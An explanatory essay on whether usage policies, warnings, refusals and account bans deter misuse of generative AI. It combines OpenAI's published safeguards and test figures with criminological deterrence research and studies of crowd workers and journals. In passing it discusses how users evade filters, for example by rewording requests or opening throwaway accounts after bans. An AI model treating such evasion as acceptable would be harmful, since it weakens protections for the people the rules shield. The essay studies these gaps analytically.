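# Do warnings and usage policies deter misuse of generative AI?

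## How a user meets the rules of an AI product

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. It uses a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer adjusts on huge amounts of existing material until the model can produce new material with similar patterns. The user types a request, called a prompt, sometimes attaches a photo or a file, and gets an output back. Generative AI was already in common use in the United States by May 2025, when Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) and found that 63% used it at least rarely, for work or for themselves.

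Some requests to AI products are misuse, meaning use that the provider's rules or the law forbid, whether or not harm follows. Providers respond with written rules, warnings, extra steps, refusals and account closures. Whether these measures lead people to make such requests less often is a separate question from whether they stop people from getting what they asked for.

How much a provider can do depends on where the model runs. A hosted service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can screen, record or refuse any prompt and close the account that sent it. Other developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately. The developer never sees those prompts, so it can't respond to them with a warning. It can still attach a licence that lists forbidden uses, and many do. *Acceptable Use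 Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected such lists from 30 developers, 12 of which had released the weights of their main model. A downloaded model may also refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, though a skilled user can undo that with more training.

Klyman calls these lists acceptable use policies, while OpenAI and others call them usage policies. They bind the user by contract. Klyman distinguishes them from model behaviour policies, which govern the model and which developers implement by training it to refuse or by filtering its output. The two don't always match, so a model can fulfil a request that breaks the contract or refuse one that no rule forbids.

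### One request, followed through

Suppose a university student wants ChatGPT to turn a photo of a twenty-year-old classmate into a sexual picture without her consent.

The student formally accepted the rules long ago. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), anyone who uses the service agrees to the terms, which require users to follow the separate usage policies. Users must be at least 13, and those under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the contract begins when a person confirms acceptance or starts using the service. Under either set of terms, a person can agree without opening the usage policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect from 20 November 2026, forbid "non-consensual intimate content", so the student's request clearly breaks them. That wording also binds someone who signed up a year before it took effect. OpenAI offers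 a form for people who want to hear about changes.

Some people use ChatGPT without signing up. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, anyone in a supported country can type a prompt without an account, one conversation at a time, so there is no account to warn or close. The student in this example has an account.

Chat products usually display a standing notice about mistakes near the prompt box. *On the usability of generative AI* (2025) describes the common form as a reminder below the box that the system may get things wrong. When Kelley and colleagues showed respondents hypothetical notices of this kind, people disliked the general ones and preferred advice on checking the results. These notices do not warn against misuse, so a student who reads one learns nothing about what might happen to someone who asks for a sexual picture of a classmate.

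A provider can also require users to attest to something at this point. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, in March 2026 users of OpenAI's video generator Sora had to attest that the people in an image had consented before they could upload it. The student could still upload an image without consent, but would have to lie to do so.

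Then the student sends the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for a 2026 image generator, describes the checks that follow, most of which the student doesn't see. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it breaks them. If the request gets through, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines the photo and the prompt before any picture exists. OpenAI analyses the two together to catch malicious edits, since an innocent photo with a short instruction can amount to one. The same model then inspects the finished picture and can withhold it from the student.

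OpenAI tested this system on prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. For sexual content, on one of the two versions of the generator, 89.1% of the prompts ended in a block and no picture, 10.4% produced a harmless picture, and 0.52% produced a forbidden picture that no check caught. The prompts were deliberately difficult and an automated system graded the results, so these figures don't measure how often real users succeed.

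A student in the 10.4% group asks for a sexual picture, gets an ordinary one, and may well conclude that the tool is clumsy. The safeguard has worked, but the student has learned nothing about a rule. Across all categories of forbidden content, 77.0% of the test prompts ended in an ordinary picture, so for many kinds of image this may be a more typical result than a refusal or the picture requested.

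If one of the checks blocks the request, the student sees a refusal, and refusals vary in how much they explain. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the moderation policies of 14 generative AI tools and the experiences of their users. A University of Chicago summary of that work describes guidance buried in terms, FAQs and support pages, and complaints from more than a thousand Reddit posts about generic explanations and identical requests that got different results. People probably write about moderation mostly when it has annoyed them, so the posts are poor evidence of how common these problems are. But they make it plausible that a refused student won't know which rule applied or whether a second try would fail too.

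A refusal need not affect the user's account. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically responds to flagged content by showing a notice that it may violate the usage policies or by blocking the reply. OpenAI may also prevent the user from sharing the chat. It issues bans only "in a very limited set of circumstances", for egregious behaviour.

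Beyond that point the provider deals with the account and no longer just with the request. An OpenAI help page on warnings and closures separates three actions:

- An account warning tells the student that activity on the account may conflict with the policies and that continued violations may lead to restrictions or closure. By itself it takes nothing away.
- A temporary safety suspension limits access for a period.
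- A closure is permanent unless the student wins an appeal.

For some violations, OpenAI warns the user first and closes the account if the problem continues. It doesn't promise to follow this order, and it can close an account immediately if the violation is serious enough.

A user is unlikely to notice the people who help enforce the rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence, describes how automated systems flag an account or conversation and trained staff then read it in context, including any pattern of behaviour over time. If they dismiss the flag, the user may never know about the review. If they find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Most enforcement involves only the company and the user, but OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate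 an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

If the classmate is sixteen, the request is no longer only a breach of contract, because it seeks sexual material of a child. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company immediately bans the accounts involved and reports all instances, both uploads and requests, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house for such reports. According to OpenAI's child safety figures for early 2025, the report may include the material itself and information about the user and the victim. NCMEC forwards it to law enforcement. A student could notice the ban at once but learn of the report much later, or never.

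As of late 2026, OpenAI's help page on warnings lists sexual content involving minors among the reasons for an account warning, and it also refers to suspensions for child abuse material. That is hard to reconcile with an immediate ban in every case. OpenAI may have changed its practice, or the two statements may cover different material.

The route is also different for a student who reaches the same model through another company's app and may never have dealt with OpenAI. For child abuse material, OpenAI notifies the app's developer, who gets a chance to ban the user. OpenAI bans developers who let a pattern of abuse persist.

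### What is on the list of penalties

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, gives a general list of six enforcement actions: account restrictions, warnings, limits on sharing content, blocked search results, limits on the visibility of custom chatbots (which OpenAI calls GPTs), and moderation of its forums. The company considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. It "may" notify the user and give reasons, and users can appeal.

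Only the account restrictions and the warnings apply directly to the person who made the request. The other four mostly control what people can find or share. The list omits refusals, the response our student is most likely to see, and reports to the authorities, the most severe consequence in the sequence. Someone who wanted to know what they were risking would have to piece it together from several pages.

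Outside China, little of this was compulsory when Klyman surveyed the field in 2024. Chinese rules from 2023 require providers to act against illegal use, with measures that include warnings, limits on functions and suspension. Klyman found no duty to enforce usage policies in either the EU's AI Act or the voluntary commitments American companies had made to their government. Developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their usage policies.

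Four of the measures the student meets work in different ways. A *warning* tells the student that a request is forbidden, illegal, watched or punishable, without restricting what they can do. *Friction* is a step that makes the request slower, more expensive or less anonymous without preventing it, such as Sora's attestation of consent. A *refusal* withholds the output, but the student keeps the account and can try again. A *ban* closes the account, which stops the student for as long as they have no other access.

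Real products combine refusals, warnings, reminders and delays. A refusal that adds "repeated violations may lead to suspension" is also a warning, and a consent box both reminds people of a rule and slows them down. If prohibited requests fall after a company introduces such a combination, it is hard to tell which part caused the drop.

### Who misuses these products, and for what

The evidence on misuse concerns five main kinds, all of which OpenAI's policies forbid: sexual imagery of children or of adults who have not consented, fraud, cybercrime, influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion, often around an election), and the use of AI in academic work where it is not allowed.

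Kinds of misuse differ in how visible the offence is when the request is made. The student's photo and prompt reveal the purpose. A fraudster's request for a polite letter about an overdue invoice looks like anyone else's, and code that tests a network for weaknesses can be used by the network's owner or by an intruder. An influence operation may consist of hundreds of posts that are each unobjectionable. In academic work, the rule that matters most usually comes from a university or a journal, and the same request can be cheating in one course and permitted homework in another. A warning that deters one kind of misuse may have no effect on the others.

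Users also differ in how much they want a particular result. Casual users act on impulse or curiosity and give up when the attempt causes them trouble. Determined users look for another way. For example, OpenAI reports that some people it has banned for illegal activity open new accounts. The same person can be either, depending on their stake in the request. Our student might be casual about a picture made on a dare and determined about one made for revenge.

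Warnings and filters also affect users with no forbidden purpose. The Reddit posts in the Chicago study include some from fiction writers whose historical or fantasy violence triggered filters, and one from a user who was "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and had stopped using a tool. If suspicious-looking requests fall after a product adds a warning, part of the drop may come from legitimate users, such as novelists, who left.

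### The question in exact form

Compared with the same product without the measure, do fewer people make harmful requests?

The comparison should be within the same product, because a strict tool and a lax one may attract different people from the start. Comparing one tool before and after a change is better, but the news, the model and the users may all have changed in the meantime. The cleanest design randomly assigns users to a version with or without the measure.

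The number of people who ask for forbidden content can also fall while the number of requests rises. Suppose 10,000 people use an image editor without a warning, and 100 of them make 300 forbidden requests in total. Another 10,000 use the same editor with a warning, and only 80 of them ask for forbidden edits, but these 80 are more persistent and make 320 requests. The warning has deterred a fifth of the people who would have asked. But if the filter misses 5% of forbidden requests in both versions, 16 forbidden pictures get out with the warning and 15 without it. A company that published only its total of blocked requests would report a rise from 285 to 304, which readers could interpret as more misuse or better filtering.

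The timing of each measure limits what it can achieve. Terms, notices and consent boxes appear before a user's first request, so they can prevent it. Refusals, account warnings and bans come after a request, so they can change only that user's later requests, unless other people hear about them and expect the same treatment.

Some of the 20 people in the example who held back may have made the picture in a different tool, and neither version of the editor would have a record of it.

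## What it would take for a warning to deter

Deterrence occurs when a person chooses not to act because of the consequences they expect. The theory developed around criminal law. The eighteenth-century Italian reformer Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that a punishment is harsh enough once it outweighs the good the offender expected from the crime, allowing for how certain the punishment is. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham put numbers on this in *The Rationale of Punishment*. If a crime yields £10 and the chance of punishment is one in two, a £10 penalty deters only as much as a certain loss of £5, so the penalty must be £20 to match the gain.

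The economist Gary Becker turned the idea into a formal model. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected value to them exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. That expected value is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is what the offence brings in money and satisfaction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is how much the person values a given outcome. A separate variable covers other influences, including the person's willingness to break the law at all.

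For someone who values gains and losses in proportion to their size, the formula shrinks to Y − p × f. If we add the costs that no court or company imposes, a person holds back when

p × L + M > G

G is the gain from the forbidden request, p is the chance of being caught, L is the penalty, and M is the moral and social discomfort, such as guilt or the thought of what a friend would say. All four are the user's estimates, so a provider can close thousands of accounts without deterring someone who has never heard of a closure, and a user who wrongly believes that staff read every prompt may hold back. A warning doesn't change the true chance of being caught or the true penalty, so it deters only if it raises the user's estimate of p or L, or brings M to mind.

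### A ban that costs 50

Suppose a forbidden picture is worth 10 to a user and their account is worth 50, leaving M out for now. If the user puts the chance of a ban at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from asking is 0.05. Doubling the penalty to 100 raises that only to 0.1, still far below 10. With the penalty at 50, raising the perceived chance to 1 in 5 brings the expected loss to 10. The user is then indifferent, and a slight twinge of conscience would be enough to deter them.

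This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of certainty. Raising the chance of a penalty from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5 multiplies it by 200, and multiplying the size of the penalty by 200 would also give an expected penalty of 10. But the chance can rise as much as a thousandfold, whereas a company that sells subscriptions has nothing to take away that is worth 10,000 to this user.

Now suppose the user can replace a banned account in a few minutes with a fresh email address, so a ban means a loss of 2 instead of 50. With a 1-in-5 chance of a ban, the expected loss drops from 10 to 0.4. Even a certain ban would mean a loss of only 2, so no amount of detection will deter the user as long as they still get the picture.

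A ban threatens some people far more than others. A customer with years of saved work or an employer-provided account has a lot to lose, but a determined user can misuse the product from an account they don't care about.

The provider can also deter misuse by reducing the expected gain. Bentham thought that if the law always took away the gains from a crime, nobody would commit it. If only about 0.5% of attempts succeed, as in OpenAI's tests with difficult sexual prompts, a picture worth 10 to the user is worth about 0.05 per attempt on average, and even the effort of typing might outweigh that. But this only discourages users who know the odds are poor, and first-time users usually don't.

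### Certainty against severity

The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for American policymakers, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Most criminologists would agree, but this doesn't follow from expected losses alone. A 1-in-5 chance of losing 50 and a 1-in-10 chance of losing 100 both have an expected loss of 10. Becker showed that a risk-neutral person treats them alike, a cautious person fears the larger loss more, and a person who likes risk fears the likelier loss more. In his model, certainty therefore deters more than severity only if offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face.

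The criminologist Daniel Nagin points out in *Deterrence*, which restates a review he published in 2013, that getting caught has consequences of its own, such as censure from family and friends and a loss of standing. These may be much worse than the official penalty, and they follow from arrest however light the sentence. A report to the police could bring such consequences, but an account ban is less likely to, since only the user and the company need ever know about it.

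Becker cites early studies of American states in which the probability of punishment usually had a larger effect on crime than its severity. Nagin gives little weight to studies of that generation, because crime rates can also affect punishment, and because prison reduces crime by locking people up as well as by deterring others. He relies on newer work, including five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing.

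Two of the five found that the threat of prison worked. One was a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, in which the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay. The other examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more. It compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of something that didn't count as one. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes, a modest reduction given the severity of the threatened sentence.

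The remaining studies found no deterrent effect. Tougher federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, made no apparent difference. In Florida, offending didn't drop noticeably when people turned 18 and came under the adult courts. A national survey of young men is especially relevant to warnings because it suggests that people's beliefs about a penalty can change without their behaviour changing. When the men reached the age of majority, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

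The results for policing are much more consistent. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply. In Washington, crime around the Mall fell during terror alerts, when police presence reportedly rose by half. In a randomised experiment at high-crime spots, roughly doubling patrols cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%.

Nagin concludes that nearly all the evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime concerns the chance of being caught, rather than the later steps of prosecution and conviction. He also thinks police deter mainly by being visible, which stops people from starting, and much less by catching them afterwards. If that carries over to generative AI, a message that appears while the user is typing should deter more than a staff review several days later.

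I would not assume that the effect is as large for AI misuse, though. When Denmark lost its police, fraud rose less than robbery, and a person misusing a chatbot alone is more like a fraudster than a street robber. The trial on court fines also shows that a likely punishment is not enough. Jail worked there because it was both likely and unpleasant, but a ban on a throwaway account is hardly unpleasant.

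### What people believe about the risk

Punishment deters people only to the extent that they know about it, as Bentham observed in *The Rationale of Punishment*. Apel's review of the research, *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, concludes that people have an imperfect idea of legal penalties but respond to changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour that matters to them. A review from the research company NSI (2024) finds that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, influence whether they break rules. It ranks the speed of punishment below certainty but above severity. Nagin is more cautious about speed, which researchers have studied much less.

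Even where enforcement clearly reduces crime, the reason is uncertain. Barnum, Pogarsky and Nagin (2021), in *Sanction risk perceptions, coherence, and deterrence*, note that such studies usually assume, without testing it, that people perceived a higher risk of punishment. *Arrested Development* (2016), an article on policing and deterrence, suggests that these perceptions are partly intuitive judgments that depend on mental shortcuts. If so, a vivid warning could frighten a user who has no idea how likely punishment is.

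A warning's deterrent effect could also wear off. Suppose a warning convinces a user that each forbidden request carries a 1-in-5 chance of a ban. The user sends ten and nothing happens. If the warning were accurate, the chance of avoiding a ban would be only about 11% after ten requests and about 1% after twenty. A sensible user would conclude that the warning was a bluff. Someone who obeyed it from the start would never find out, so an empty threat may keep deterring casual users long after determined ones have stopped believing it.

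### Taking away the excuse

When a new account costs almost nothing, p × L stays small whatever the provider does, so deterrence has to come mostly from M. A rival view of warnings starts from M. It comes from situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that tries to change the setting of an offence rather than the offender's character. Its older methods make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (1997) adds a fourth aim, removing excuses, which he thinks is particularly useful against offences that ordinary people commit when they get the chance, such as tax evasion, drunk driving and stealing from an employer.

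The underlying psychology is older. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, asked why young delinquents break laws they believe in. They proposed that delinquents justify an offence to themselves beforehand, which frees them to commit it without feeling like bad people. The two sociologists described five kinds of justification. A student who wants a sexual picture of a classmate might use any of them:

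- Denial of responsibility: "The app made it, not me."
- Denial of injury: "It's only a fake."
- Denial of the victim: "She had it coming."
- Condemnation of the condemners: "That company built its model on other people's photos."
- Appeal to higher loyalties: "I did it for my friends."

Sykes and Matza added that people are less aware of a victim who is absent, unknown or abstract. The classmate isn't in the room when the student types the prompt, and a fraudster may never learn the victims' names.

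On this account, a warning works by making the excuse harder to believe. "The person in this photo has not agreed to this" contradicts "it's only a fake" without mentioning a penalty. Timing matters too. Clarke argues that a sign reading "Shoplifting is stealing" belongs in a shop with a theft problem, where people are deciding whether to steal, not on a school noticeboard. Terms of use accepted a year ago are much more like the noticeboard. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance on preventing crime, lists signatures on customs declarations as another way to alert conscience. Sora's attestation of consent is a similar device.

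The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for policing. Clarke's more striking examples of clear rules involve more than a reminder. A Manhattan restaurant cut its Thanksgiving no-shows from 65 to zero by taking card numbers that it could charge. The British television campaigns he cites against TV licence evasion accompanied crackdowns and showed the police and courts treating offenders as common criminals. He also notes that the government produced no evidence for the sharp rise in licence applications that it claimed. Sykes and Matza called the research on their theory "scattered and fragmentary". It is also hard to know whether an excuse someone gives after an offence had occurred to them before it. Trials of online warnings and experiments on delegating dishonesty to machines are more direct tests.

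The two explanations imply different messages. If warnings work mainly by deterrence, they should say that someone is watching and what will happen to violators, and their effect should fade if no consequences follow. If they work mainly by removing excuses, they should name the rule or the person it protects. Such a warning could work even on a user without an account, but it would do little to someone who feels no guilt. Real warnings often do both, so when one works, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

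### Deterring some people, or only some requests

General deterrence is the effect of a penalty on everyone who knows about it, while specific deterrence is its effect on the person punished. A ban achieves specific deterrence only if the banned user returns and follows the rules more carefully.

Punishing people doesn't reliably deter them from offending again. Nagin and his colleagues found that, compared with penalties such as probation, prison had no effect on later offending or slightly increased it. This finding may not apply to account bans, which are much milder than prison, but it is a good reason to check what banned users do next.

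The threat of punishment can also lead people to offend less often, less seriously or more carefully instead of stopping, which is called restrictive deterrence. Guan and Lo (2021), in *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, reviewed 34 studies of people who use, sell or produce drugs, most of them based on interviews. Some dealers sold cannabis instead of heroin because the penalty was lower, which reduces harm. Others hid a sale inside an elaborate handshake, which mainly makes the offence harder to see.

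Cutting back makes sense when the risk of a ban grows with each request. If each request carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a ban, someone who sends 300 has about a 26% chance of at least one ban, while someone who sends 30 has about a 3% chance. The user who cuts back will probably keep the account and can still get up to 30 forbidden pictures.

The more careful offender is a bigger problem for a provider, because a warning can give them useful information. Clarke recounts how pickpockets on the London Underground stood near signs about theft and watched which pockets passengers checked. A message that identifies the exact phrase behind a refusal could similarly help a user rephrase the request.

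### What may lie behind a fall in misuse

Suppose a provider introduces a warning, tightens its bans at the same time, and sees the number of forbidden requests it detects fall from 1,000 a week to 600. The missing 400 might break down like this (the numbers are invented):

| What happened | Requests | Effect on harm |
|---|---:|---|
| The warning deterred people | 60 | Falls |
| Banned people could no longer send requests (incapacitation) | 90 | Falls until they get new accounts |
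| People used another tool (displacement) | 110 | Moves elsewhere |
| People reworded requests and the filter missed them (better disguise) | 80 | Stays or rises |
| People lost interest in a new feature (fading novelty) | 60 | Would have fallen anyway |

The company could truthfully announce a 40% fall in detected misuse, although the warning had deterred only 6% of the original requests.

Displacement is often smaller than people expect. Clarke cites a review of 55 studies, 22 of which found no displacement. None found that all the crime had moved. When West Germany enforced its helmet law, motorcycle thefts fell by more than 100,000 between 1980 and 1986, because a thief without a helmet now stood out. Car thefts rose by only a few thousand. Cars don't offer the same thrill and may be harder to steal.

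An image generator is much easier to replace than a motorcycle. If another tool will make the same picture, the user only has to open a different page, so low displacement in street crime is weak evidence of low displacement here. The steering lock may be a better comparison. West Germany required locks on all cars, and theft fell and stayed down. Britain required them only on new cars, so thieves turned to older ones and had time to learn how to defeat the locks. Like the British rule, a safeguard in a single AI product leaves users with alternatives, especially when they can download other models and run them privately.

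### Studies that could separate the causes

In a trial that randomly assigns users to see the warning or not, both groups should have the same filter and ban policy. Fading interest in the feature then affects them equally. Bans can also reduce forbidden requests by removing users, so researchers can exclude that effect by counting the people who make a first forbidden request, before any of them could have been banned for one. The study should run for months because users may get used to the warning.

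Such a trial has to be large. Suppose 1% of users make a forbidden request when they see no warning, and 0.8% do when they see one. With 10,000 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that big about 13% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 35,000 people in each group. A large provider could easily run a trial that size, but an outside researcher probably couldn't.

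To detect misuse that users have disguised better, reviewers would have to grade a random sample of all requests, without knowing which group each came from. The sample must include requests the filter let through, because the filter's own records can't reveal the misuse it missed. Measuring displacement to other tools requires data from outside the product, such as a panel of volunteers who let researchers see which other tools they use. Even then, researchers will miss some of it. Clarke quotes two criminologists who point out that the more widely a study looks for displaced crime, the more thinly that crime is spread and the harder it is to distinguish from ordinary variation.

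To find out why a warning works, researchers could show one group a message about bans and another a message about the person in the photo, then ask some users in each group how likely they thought a ban was. *Deterrence*, Nagin's other 2013 review, lists measuring such perceptions as a research priority. If the message about the victim reduced requests without changing the perceived risk of a ban, that would favour the account based on excuses.

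Users also talk to one another, which can make a warning look less effective than it is. Clarke describes a fleet of 80 buses in England where only a few had cameras, but vandalism fell across the whole fleet, apparently because children thought most buses had them. If users who weren't shown a warning hear about it, they may hold back too, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Assigning whole countries or regions at random would reduce this problem but leave fewer units to compare.

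If a provider won't run a trial, its ordinary rules may still allow a fair comparison. For example, if it closes accounts after three violations, researchers could adapt the Californian design and compare users with two violations to similar users whose second violation was dismissed on appeal. Another violation would close the accounts of the first group but not the second.

Changes in enforcement can also help separate deterrence from the effect of removing users, if the cause of the change is unrelated to the level of misuse. If a technical fault stopped all bans for a week and nobody noticed, users' beliefs about enforcement would stay the same, so any immediate rise in misuse would come from people whom bans would otherwise have kept out. If a provider announced stricter bans a week before introducing them, users' beliefs would change first, and a fall in misuse during that week could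 not come from the new bans removing people.

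## Usage policies: who reads them and who keeps to them

A usage policy is the first measure against misuse that a user encounters and the cheapest for a provider to adopt. It can deter people only if they know what it forbids and either expect the company to enforce it or feel bound by it anyway. No AI provider appears to have published a trial comparing users who had a policy with users who didn't. The best measurements come from academic research, where journals, conferences and people who pay for online tasks have set rules on AI use and then checked who followed them.

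### What the lists contain

Klyman read the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69, OpenAI's and Cohere's had 46 each, Perplexity's had 12, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute, a laboratory in the United Arab Emirates, had 6. Klyman treated two restrictions as the same only if their wording nearly matched, so a longer list may be more detailed without forbidding more. All 30 policies forbade illegal content, so even the shortest covered fraud.

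Some differences are real, though. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but child sexual abuse material appeared by name in only 21, political content in 9, weapons in 7 and plagiarism in 4. DeepSeek broadly prohibited some types of sexual content, while Meta and Mistral named only prostitution and sexual violence. Under those two policies, the student with the classmate's photo would probably have had to find the relevant rule under harassment or privacy. Many restrictions had nothing to do with harm to the public. For example, 22 of the 30 developers forbade people to train other models on the output or build a competing service.

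The lists of banned uses also change. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line banning "military and warfare" uses. Anthropic, one of the nine that restricted political content in Klyman's count, announced in August 2025 that it would replace its broad ban on campaigning and lobbying with a narrower one on deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. Someone who read a policy two years ago may well be wrong about what it forbids now.

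Users can learn little from these documents about their chance of being caught. In an earlier post, Klyman reported that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policy, and only 2 gave users any justification when they enforced it. The number of restrictions doesn't indicate the chance of being caught either. Developers that release their models' weights listed slightly more restrictions on average than those that don't (24.5 against 20), although they can rarely see what their users do. Klyman suggests that an extra rule may be less of a burden to a developer that can't enforce it anyway.

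Klyman argues that the policies can dissuade people even without enforcement, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and will follow a clear rule. According to the later study, businesses can be expected to comply because they fear legal trouble, but the policies are "unlikely to fundamentally change the behavior of the average individual user". Neither view is based on measurements. Counting well-behaved users as a success would also overstate the deterrent effect, because most of them never wanted to do anything the policies prohibit.

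### Accepting terms without reading them

In the standard experiment on reading terms, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms allowed it to share users' data with their employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. 98% of the students missed these clauses. They spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read properly. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" button.

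OpenAI's usage policies are in a separate document, so users are probably no more likely to read them than NameDrop's terms, which were shown to everyone.

People can guess some rules without reading the policy. A student can work out that a company probably objects to sexual pictures of a classmate made without her consent. For such obvious offences, the written policy adds little to what people already assume. Other rules are impossible to guess. AI21 Labs, for example, forbade users to post its output automatically on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. A policy can't deter anyone from breaking a rule like that if nobody reads it.

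A declaration is harder to miss than a page of terms, because the user has to do something. Sora's attestation of consent is one example. It resembles an idea that was popular with governments for several years, which was to have people sign a promise of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people lied less when they signed first. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a group that included the original researchers, found no such difference in five variations with 4,559 people and a direct repeat with 1,235. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after outside analysts found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one of its experiments.

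Those experiments compared signing early with signing late, not with not signing at all, so they don't show that pledges are useless, as people sometimes conclude. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) compared taking an oath with taking none in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They had 21,506 people play a game in which lying about their income earned them money, and gave most of them one of 21 different oaths first. Ten of the oaths raised honest payment of tax by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath, and the other eleven had no clear effect. So a promise can matter a little even when nobody checks it, at least for small lies in a game, and the wording makes a big difference. A consent box that people tick out of habit could easily have no clear effect either.

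### Asking people not to use AI

Crowd workers do small paid tasks online, such as labelling pictures or summarising text. Researchers often hire them to learn how people think or write, and a worker who hands the job to a chatbot spoils the data. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) measured how common this was and then tried to reduce it.

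They first paid 168 workers on the platform Prolific to summarise abstracts of medical papers, with no instructions about AI. A classifier that they had trained on human and machine summaries put the share written with AI at about a third. Three weeks later they hired 720 more workers and randomly divided them into nine groups. Some workers saw no request about AI, others saw an indirect one asking them to use their own words, and others a direct one. The researchers combined each version with a normal page, a page that showed the abstract as an image so that nobody could copy its text, or a page with copying and pasting disabled. These are the classifier's estimates of AI use in each group:

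| Request to the worker | Normal page | Abstract as an image | Copy-paste disabled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut AI use by nearly half, from 27.6% to about 16%. Alone, a direct request reduced it only to 24.0%, and disabling copy-paste reduced it to 24.1%. With about 80 people in each group, differences that small could be due to chance. Averaging across the groups gives more reliable estimates, in which the direct request lowered AI use by about 6 percentage points and each obstacle lowered it by about 7. The polite hint about using one's own words had no clear effect.

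The direct request also warned workers that the researchers would be watching for AI use. The 6 points are therefore the combined effect of being asked and being warned, and the experiment can't show how many people would have complied with the request alone. Knowing that researchers had studied AI use among crowd workers made no significant difference.

Afterwards, Veselovsky and colleagues asked everyone whether they had used AI and promised that the answer would not affect their pay or their account. On the normal page, 15.8% of workers who had seen no request admitted it, compared with only 3.0% of those who had seen the direct request. The classifier's estimate of AI use had barely changed. If those figures are about right, the request changed what workers admitted much more than what they did. Among 31 workers whose speed or pasted text almost proved that they had used ChatGPT, only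 11 admitted it. A company that introduced a rule and then surveyed its users about compliance could therefore greatly overestimate how many followed it.

Among summaries classified as human, those written after the direct request kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's key terms. It isn't clear why. AI summaries kept more key terms than human ones (40.1% against 31.2%), so anyone who keeps AI out of this task gets human writing that contains less of the information. Disabling copy-paste also deprives the researcher of a useful clue to AI use. In the first experiment, the classifier attributed 55% of summaries to AI when the worker had copied text, and 9% when the worker hadn't.

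These numbers are from July 2023, and the obstacles have become less effective since then. Chatbots now read screenshots, so showing the text as an image probably stops very few people. Researchers still rely mostly on asking workers not to use AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers and 44 had noticed AI use in those answers. Roughly 30 of the 44 had taken precautions. Two thirds of this group had used warnings, and one third had disabled copy-paste. All of them had found AI text anyway, but that doesn't prove that warnings fail, because only researchers who had found AI text were asked about precautions. Velutharambath and colleagues add that a warning might even give workers the idea of using AI.

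### Rules that journals don't check

Most academic journals allow AI but ask authors to disclose its use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the rules of 5,114 leading journals and estimated the amount of AI-written text in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy. AI-written text increased steeply from 2023 in journals with and without a policy, at rates that did not differ significantly.

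Most of the journals' policies required disclosure rather than banning AI, although the title suggests a failed ban. Of the 5,114 journals, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could find, 2 allowed AI freely and 27 prohibited it, which was too few for He and Bu to analyse bans separately. Nearly all the journals that required disclosure allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing. An author who polished a paper with ChatGPT and said so would have followed the rules and still added to the AI text that He and Bu counted.

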